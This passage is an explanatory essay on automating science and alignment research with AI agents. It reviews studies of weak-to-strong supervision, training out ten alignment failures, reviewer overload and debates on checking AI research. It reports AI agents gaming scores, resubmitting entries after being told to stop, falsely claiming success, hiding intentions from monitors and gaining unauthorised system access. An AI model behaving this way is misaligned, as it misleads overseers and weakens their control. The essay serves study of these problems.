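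The failed attempts show what a reader of the finished text could miss. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two published algorithms. After it ran out of time with 1% of the training done, it substituted a simpler, familiar algorithm and described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. Trehan and Chopra saw the same drift in several projects, and agents also tended to declare success when the results were plainly bad. Human editors had to tone down the claims in the drafts. Without people watching, an agent could have written a fluent paper about a method it never ran, and reviewers would have had to read the code to notice. Agents4Science audited the code, but most conferences don't have time to do that.

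Kong and colleagues describe the same problem across the field: code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, and fluent manuscripts that hide unsupported claims. They add that AI reviewers can be lenient or open to manipulation, and that fully automated systems had not consistently met the standards of major conferences by mid-2026.

AI reviewers look more useful for finding errors than for judging a paper's importance. When GPT-6 Astra flags a mistake in a derivation, a physicist can check that line, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Nobody can check a model's assessment of a paper's importance this way. This difference matters to anyone hoping to reduce human reviewers' workload, because much of a reviewer's report is about whether the work was worth doing.

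### More to read and more to test

Kong and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper received three four-hour reviews, the reviewing would take 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks.

Submissions to the preprint server arXiv are already rising quickly. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, count 230,322 new papers from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. Listings in mathematics rose by 33.5%, and the share of mathematics authors with at least five papers in those eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. The timing fits the spread of capable models, but the count can't show which papers involved AI or how good they were.

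For what individual scientists experience, the best evidence is a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who use AI save nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. But some of the saving goes on checking what the AI produced. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives the figures from the survey of 637 scientists:

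| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output (of those who save time) | 89% |
| Spend more than a quarter of it on checking (of those who save time) | 46% |

A typical researcher who spends even a quarter of the seven hours checking AI output still saves about five hours. The larger burden probably comes in the later stages, since a scientist who reads and approves a hypothesis still has to test it.

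These are scientists' own estimates, and the online panels used to recruit them may over-represent heavy users of AI. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) asked Codreanu how good the waiting hypotheses are. Codreanu said the study hadn't looked at this, but he suspects most are worth considering because scientists bothered to put them in the queue. The AI ideas in Si's study also seemed worth considering to reviewers, but no longer did after someone had tried them.

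According to the screening formula, a longer queue is useful only if someone can pick out its best entries with few false positives. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value. *TasteVal* provides some support for this where results come back quickly, but *TASTE* provides very little where they don't. About half of the scientists also said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, which might produce answers sooner but make them less interesting.

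Records of what scientists do are harder to interpret than what scientists remember doing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. A follow-up could be a check, but it could also be a request for clarification or revision. The chats also don't show when a scientist tested an answer against her own data. Scientists may therefore have checked the answers to the other two thirds of requests outside the chat, or not at all.

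### A model of overloaded reviewers

Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, asks what happens to peer review as research becomes cheaper to produce. He cites data from a major submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% to 22%. If invitations had exactly doubled, the number accepted would hardly have changed.

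Achim's model has researchers, an editor and reviewers. Each researcher knows the quality of their own work, called its type θ, but the editor doesn't. The editor sees only the work's scope, *x* (how broad and ambitious it is), and chooses the depth of review, *r*. A review produces verified value *v*(*x*, *r*, θ), the scientific contribution it is expected to establish, and takes up reviewers' time ℓ(*x*, *r*, θ), the verification load. Value rises with both scope and depth but has an upper limit. The load is unbounded, and as either scope or depth grows without limit, so does the time needed to establish any given amount of value.

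Researchers want their work to have a high verified value but must spend resources to produce it. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect their review to establish more. The editor knows this and picks the best possible rule, so editorial mistakes don't cause the problems that follow.

Suppose that an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 10 weeks and a weak one 30, and that either would work up to 20 weeks to get the thorough review it would receive. The strong researcher writes the paper and the weak one doesn't, so the editor can tell them apart by what they submit. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the paper takes them 1 week and 3 weeks, so both write it. The editor could keep the weak researcher out by demanding a paper ten times as broad, which would again take them 10 and 30 weeks. But the reviewers would then have ten times as much to check, and AI hasn't made them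 faster.

At some point this uses more time than the reviewers have. The editor must then treat strong and weak researchers more alike, and the papers that get attention are worse on average. Reviewing becomes less worthwhile, so reviewers offer less of their time, which reduces verified knowledge further. Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, both reviewer time and verified knowledge stop rising and may fall, however well the editor chooses. They definitely fall if the need to deter imitation still constrains the editor's choices. If the editor could see quality directly, the same technology would never reduce either.

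This is a more precise version of Ma's argument that the work of writing a paper used to act as a rough filter. There is some evidence that the filter is failing. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues in which more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written by people, but a lower chance for papers written with the help of language models. An editor who still relied on good prose would therefore favour the wrong papers.

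Achim proves the result for an idealised journal and hasn't fitted the model to data, so we can't use it to determine whether any real field has reached the threshold. The model also allows for an overall improvement, because cheaper research saves money even if less of it is verified. Its main result assumes that the technology of writing improves while the technology of checking stays fixed, which is clearly wrong in mathematics. Proof checkers have made one part of quality, correctness, directly visible there. Achim's bottleneck disappears in that case, though an editor still has to decide whether a correct theorem is worth attention.

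Achim shows that faster checking, or better information about quality before review begins, would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer. Submission fees that depend on a paper's scope could also replace the lost deterrent. In his example with two types of researcher, such fees restore the outcome an editor would choose if they could see quality, as long as research has become easy enough to produce.

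## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In two studies published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents alignment problems that could be graded by outcome. The agents proposed methods, ran the experiments, looked at their scores and tried again. They outscored human researchers in both studies, though under conditions that favoured the agents.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

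People can train today's models partly because they can usually recognise a good answer. If a model becomes much more capable than its trainers, some of their judgements will be wrong, and the model may learn their mistakes. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, using two AI models. A weak model labels the training examples, making many errors, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to perform better than the weak one.

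Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models from the Qwen family, the student about eight times the size of the teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Their score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

The ceiling is the student's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% using the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

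Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, tools for training models, and access to a shared forum. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the student model or giving some training examples more weight. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, the researchers' score would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' to 79.4%.

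Some of the agents' methods are simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, which scored 0.78, compares the teacher's labels with the student's predictions, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and corrects the labels accordingly.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The study therefore can't show whether an agent has better ideas than a researcher. It does show that $18,000 buys many attempts at a problem that can be scored automatically, and that on this problem the attempts produced good results.

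### Transfer to other data and a production model

A method can score 0.97 on one dataset and fail on another. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding tasks, in which the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relies on the student's own first guesses, which are much poorer for code.

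The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78, so it is still unknown how the top method would do at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was their crude measure of Sonnet's own preferences, which required it to answer A or B immediately. They may be right, but the only evidence so far about a production model is this one trial, which found no clear benefit.

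### Scores raised the wrong way

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers. Others kept the luckiest of many random runs, or used feedback from the scoring system to learn about the test. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on, but they predicted none of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

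Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries, but the PGR of 0.97 may still be too high. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could request scores as often as they liked, so they gradually began tuning their methods to the held-out test. Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 75% and the test has 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the top score will be about 3.4 points too high by luck. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, this adds 0.17 to that method's PGR. Luck of that size couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily change the order of the methods near the top.

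The usual defence against overfitting is to include test questions from a different source or of a different difficulty. Wen and colleagues did this, but on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed. They therefore recommend letting agents work on several datasets and then testing the results on entirely new ones. By that standard, the 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents developed the method on chat data and could not fit it to the other two tasks.

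Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments may make up for being poor at judging which ideas are promising, the skill that *TASTE* tests. This is reasonable if experiments are cheap and the score is sound. But Anthropic also points out that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't make current models general-purpose alignment scientists.

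### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study with better protection against overfitting. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and an AI monitor read their code before it ran.

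The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. It is calculated as a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a poor result on any one of them lowers it sharply. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but scores 40%, and it would score zero if it made no progress on the third.

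The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, in files that only the scoring program could open. The table gives the best results that Chen and colleagues charted. The last column does not account for damage to the model's general abilities, which some of the human ideas caused.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
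|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
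| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | None submitted |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | None submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | None submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

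For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The agents' methods beat the untrained model on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the less biased test because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods.

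Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential, because results on a single benchmark could overstate how well a method worked. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks from the same set, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

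### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and the team then implemented it. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed a method, after an average of 6.4 hours.

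According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, and humans closed an average of 20%. These averages compare the agents' best method from each run with a typical human idea. The best human idea closed 68%.

More importantly, the researchers wrote one proposal without testing anything or seeing a score, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues say the experiment is therefore less a direct comparison than evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

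The two best methods for reducing deception both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version adds refinements, including pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. Both sides had access to the basic idea, but only the agents could find out which refinements helped, which suggests that their advantage came from this. The agents did not explore especially widely, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

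Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. This suggests that one more proposal adds little once an agent has read the literature and can test what it finds there. It doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because both groups had first read the same survey of human research.

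An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics chips, while the study's rate for a researcher is $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. A fairer comparison would give people the same chips and 150 attempts each. They would probably do much better than they did here, but it would take them weeks.

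### Harm that the score can hide

Agents can raise a model's safety score by making it refuse more requests, but this also makes the model less useful. Chen and colleagues checked for this in a larger experiment, in which agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but failed the check because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. If the researchers hadn't thought of this check beforehand, they would have picked a less helpful model and recorded it as more than twice as good. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed this one.

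They were less successful at protecting other abilities. In the main study, a method failed if the model did significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. In an appendix to the web version, Chen and colleagues explain that these tests were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but if each result had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times.

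The revised paper rightly changes its description of the methods from "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it. Anthropic's summary is too generous in describing the fixes as working without degrading capabilities.

High scores may also matter less than they seem to. For two failures, deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different parts of the ranking, scoring each from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a middle-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods brought nearly all the benefit, and the winning methods added little or none.

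One explanation is that the later gains were specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also consider that such small models may have reached their limit, or that the improvement continues too slowly to detect in eight audited methods. They haven't run the experiments needed to tell which explanation is right.

Deliberate cheating was uncommon. After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in a few it had tried to disguise something the rules forbade. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor relies partly on agents describing their intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

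In the most ambitious test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples, they closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agents had chosen their best solution with the same kind of audit used to measure the gap, and the audit covered only ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply directly to alignment as a whole.

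They list other limits too. They did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would be slow. The study also does not cover research that has no score, which is the subject of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026).

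### How good the checks were

Testing a single method was inexpensive in both studies. In the August study, running the agents cost at most about $6 per method, and each method also required half an hour of training and time to score the result. Building the benchmarks, hidden tests and monitors was the expensive part, but neither study reports how much it cost.

Most of the errors were false positives, which increase with the number of attempts. A laboratory screen has the same false-positive rate however many hypotheses it tests. But an agent that sees its score can learn what scores well and try again, so a loophole that a random method would almost never hit may become the most likely result. A final test from which the agents have never received a score is therefore essential.

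Both scores are also proxies for something much harder to measure. In the weak-to-strong study, one small model stands in for people and another for a system far more capable than people. Computing the PGR requires the correct labels, which people wouldn't have in the situation the research is meant to prepare for. In the August study, benchmark questions and simulated conversations stand in for how a model will behave once people use it.

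The yeast robot Adam's test was just as automatic but required much less extrapolation, because Adam experimented on the same organism that its claims were about. Growth was still a proxy, but King's team could settle a doubtful case by testing the purified protein. There is no similar procedure for finding out whether a model is honest in general. Adam's software was also not designed to seek high readings, whereas the alignment agents kept changing their methods until their score went up.

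Neither score measures novelty. Chen and colleagues asked AI judges to rate it from 1 to 100. The winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking got 39 and 42, about the same as the human ideas. When a filter forced the agents to be more original, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. In the audits, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the old one, but the new sycophancy method was worse. Novelty matters less here than it did for Claude's enzyme system, since a known technique that makes a model more honest is still useful.

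### Who designs the evaluations

If designing evaluations is the bottleneck, an obvious response is to have agents design them too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta had an agent build benchmarks for other research agents and revise each one ten times, using the scores of the models that attempted it and criticism from AI judges. A good benchmark should be hard without being broken. With no human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

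Specific human help made a clear difference to the benchmarks the agent built. One benchmark tested whether a model could tell if an author's reply to a peer reviewer had dealt with the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version the agent built from a single sentence of direction, and 66 on the version for which a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the same change lowered the score only from 91 to 84. Each benchmark had just ten tasks, and there was only one run without human help, so the exact figures mean little. Still, they suggest that in October 2026 people were contributing something to test design that the agent wasn't.

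Arcadia Impact, a group outside Anthropic, got a more encouraging result, partly by accident. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours. In one, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so they built harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat run went similarly. These agents had a definite goal and could see where the existing test fell short, so their task may have been easier than deciding what to measure in the first place.

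The other two projects show how much people can miss. In one, the researcher reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but a closer look showed that one had been submitting near-identical entries to benefit from random variation in the score. In the other, AI judges graded an essay, and the agents repeatedly resubmitted the same text, hoping for a higher grade. They resumed even after the researchers told them to stop. Each project produced a couple of hundred entries, and the writing became harder to follow as the work went on.

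## Can alignment research be checked well enough to delegate it?

AI agents have outscored human researchers on alignment problems that people had already built tests for. AI companies would like to delegate much more, perhaps eventually including judging whether a new model is safe to deploy. Somebody would then have to tell good alignment research from bad, and people who have thought about this for years disagree about how hard that will be.

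### Finding a bug and confirming one

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, is optimistic because he thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would have trouble judging the result because it might contain many subtle bugs, which they are not good at finding. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a programmer can check whether it is real much more easily than she could have found it.

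The same approach could work for research. A model might flag that an experiment lacks a control group, and a researcher could confirm this in minutes. Scalable oversight is the term for methods in which AI systems help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. GPT-6 Astra has already helped physicists in a similar way, by reporting mistakes in their solutions that they could check.

Many everyday examples support Leike's principle. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that sudoku puzzles take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. He also points out that a team of engineers would need years to write the code behind Instagram, but checking that the website works is quick.

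### Carlsmith's plan

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, agrees that some alignment research is easy to evaluate, and builds a plan on the differences. He divides research by how people judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Experiments and mathematics settle many of the disagreements.
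- In "conceptual research", neither an experiment nor a proof is available when someone has to rely on the work, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future.

The division depends on how the work can be checked, not on how clever it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

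Alignment research includes all three kinds. Lowering a model's sycophancy score is number-go-up research. A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues is an example of normal science. They penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that it kept cheating but hid the intentions. Working out which dangers a future model might pose is mostly conceptual.

Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, where people have a good record of agreeing on what is true. It has some advantages over those fields, since researchers can look at every number inside a model and run many of their experiments at computer speed, while the robot Adam needed about four days for each yeast experiment. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate this work first, do an enormous amount of it, and use the results to get better at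 checking conceptual work.

For example, researchers could take recent results in string theory that a model has never seen. They would ask physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory by themselves, to work out the answers with the model's help. If two copies of the model debated each question and the physicists usually reached the right answer, that would be evidence that debate lets people check work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and see which kinds of AI assistance help those readers spot them.

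The plan also involves studying the system that did the work. Carlsmith compares this to a police investigator judging a detailed and consistent alibi, which is good evidence unless the suspect is a brilliant enough liar to have made it up. Similarly, a polished research paper is better evidence when readers have independent reasons to think its author, human or AI, was trying to get the right answer. One way to get such reasons is to train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the results to estimate how it will do on problems nobody can mark.

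Carlsmith's fairly modest goal is AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, with people still evaluating the work. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this, but he also considers failure plausible because the checks may be inadequate, the models may be scheming, or companies may not spend enough time and money. He concedes that any argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

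### Where checking is harder

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that checking work is generally easier than doing it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic. Wentworth reasons that if checking solutions were generally easy, people could delegate almost anything. But he expects that careful study would show most of the things he has bought for his house to be worse than they should be, in ways he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to improve qualities that customers don't check.

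He also gives an example from computer science. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Some people have replied that a customer can send back any program she doesn't understand and ask for one that obviously stops. This works if she can recognise what she doesn't understand. It is less reassuring if she has been rewarding the programmer for code that looks obviously correct, because some of that code may look correct without being so.

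The scientific record supports Leike in some cases and Wentworth in others, depending largely on the form of the claim. When the claim is that something exists, whoever finds it can show it to everyone else, as with the factors of RSA-896, the Jacobian counterexample, the mistakes Astra found, or a bug in code. But "this code has no bugs" is a claim about every line and every input, so no single example can establish it. Wei's example has the same limit, since a visitor can see that a website loads but not that it keeps passwords safe.

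Drug research is a clear example of work that takes longer to check than to produce. Insilico needed about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate for lung fibrosis, and years later no one knows whether the drug works. A mathematical claim about infinitely many cases can be easy to check if it comes with a formal proof, but nobody knows how to write such a proof that a large language model will never deceive its users.

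A recent search for misbehaviour shows how hard it is to establish that nothing is left to find. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had used AI agents to choose about 141,000 transcripts to scan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for an outside group, and they contained a fourth incident.

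Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what those four looked like. Confirming each incident was probably easier than making sure the search hadn't missed any.

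### The AI Security Institute's argument

The most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research comes from Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that relying on it could end in disaster even if the AI agents doing the research are not scheming.

They start from what the research has to deliver, an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next model has no hidden objectives. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. In the plan they consider, people first confirm that one model isn't scheming. That model helps assess its successor, which helps assess the next, and so on, with people doing less of the work each time. A mistake in one assessment could therefore lead to a misaligned model helping to assess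 its successor.

The evidence for such an assessment has to come from proxies, because developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They can test its honesty, look for warning signs inside it and experiment on weaker models, but someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

That judgement is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that it is an especially difficult one. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is also fuzzy, because the rules are hard to write down, but people are good at it. When people judge what an experiment implies about a much more capable model, they may make the same mistake repeatedly. Nineteenth-century physicists made a similarly persistent mistake. They widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better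 theory changed their minds.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to catch. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 ordinary errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training stops the agent from repeating the 74, its next batch of papers will contain 8 ordinary errors and 18 subtle ones, of which reviewers will find 9 and miss 17. The number they find has fallen by 88%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 35%.

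The research in this example still improves, but by much less than the reviewers would think. It could get worse if training taught the agent to replace noticeable errors with subtle ones. Something similar happened when agents found new loopholes after Wen and colleagues closed the old ones, but those agents were optimizing a score, which is easier to exploit than a careful reader.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Current models don't always report their failures honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded, and reviewers can catch this kind of cheating fairly easily. The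 worry is that models may behave similarly in work that is harder to check.

In most sciences, researchers eventually notice their mistakes because later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because researchers may discover a mistake only by deploying a dangerous model. Regulators can withdraw a drug that harms patients, but a dangerous model might be able to stop its developer from withdrawing it.

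This step of the argument depends on how suddenly failures become serious. Anthropic's four incidents were real failures, but the company could investigate them and change its procedures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning. If dangerous behaviour always appears first in a mild form, developers will have chances to learn from it. The argument is strongest for a model capable enough to hide its behaviour until it can do serious damage.

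### Ten studies with one assumption

Even if every study is sound, someone can combine the studies badly. Suppose ten studies each produce results that are three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, their combined results are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, times as likely if the model is safe. A person who started out thinking the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about one in 59,000.

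Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, the studies will look just as favourable for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Compared with a safe model, the probability that an unsafe one would produce these ten results is:

0.8 × (1/59,049) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.20001

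The evidence therefore favours safety by 1/0.20001, or about five to one. The same person should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about one in six.

More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because even a thousand of them couldn't raise the total above five to one. If checking the assumption reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the original ten studies would favour safety by about 50 to one. Using different assumptions would also help. If five studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the total would be about 24 to one.

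Something like this happened at the A-Lab. Other chemists questioned the assumption that the atoms in its products were ordered, which cast doubt on 24 of its 36 reported successes at once. Those 24 had looked like separate pieces of evidence that the lab could make new compounds.

The chemists could name the assumption and test it. In alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues expect some shared assumptions to be obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique, and others to remain unknown. Copies of one AI model may share blind spots because they were trained the same way, and the people who review their work may have other blind spots in common. A new ability can also undermine many studies at once. If a model learned to interfere with its own training, for example, every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable.

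Reading only the most important studies would simplify the problem, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent design a few new experiments that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would see only those experiments and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. If it succeeded, people would have much less to check.

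### Discounting research by AI

One critic of the paper has argued that people are less gullible than it assumes. They will know that AI-generated research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, so they will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity, and decision-makers will mostly stay close to their earlier beliefs.

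Cautious people do seem to treat unfamiliar sources this way, and it makes the worst outcome less likely. But it matters how they apply the discount. If a reader halves the strength of each study in the example, from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and still multiplies the results, ten studies give about 58:1, which is more than ten times too strong. She would have to count each study as only about 1.17:1 to reach the right total, and a hundred studies would need a different discount. She has to limit the total itself, which requires knowing what the studies have in common.

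The published response to this criticism agrees that knowing how far to trust AI-generated research is probably a central problem, and discusses whether better tools could make it easier. One possible tool would have each agent state its hypothesis in advance and provide a script for repeating the work. It would also show which projects share a dataset or an assumption, so that people who found a flaw in one project could see which others to doubt. The researcher trying to build such a tool hasn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

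Lost productivity could also be dangerous. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research because he fears that people working without AI help will be too slow to keep up with AI systems that improve themselves. If developers trust AI-generated research too little to use it, they will have the same problem, unless they slow down the development of more capable models.

Bowkis and colleagues don't think scalable oversight solves the problem yet. Debate can break a large question into smaller ones, but some of these, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model, still require judgement. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

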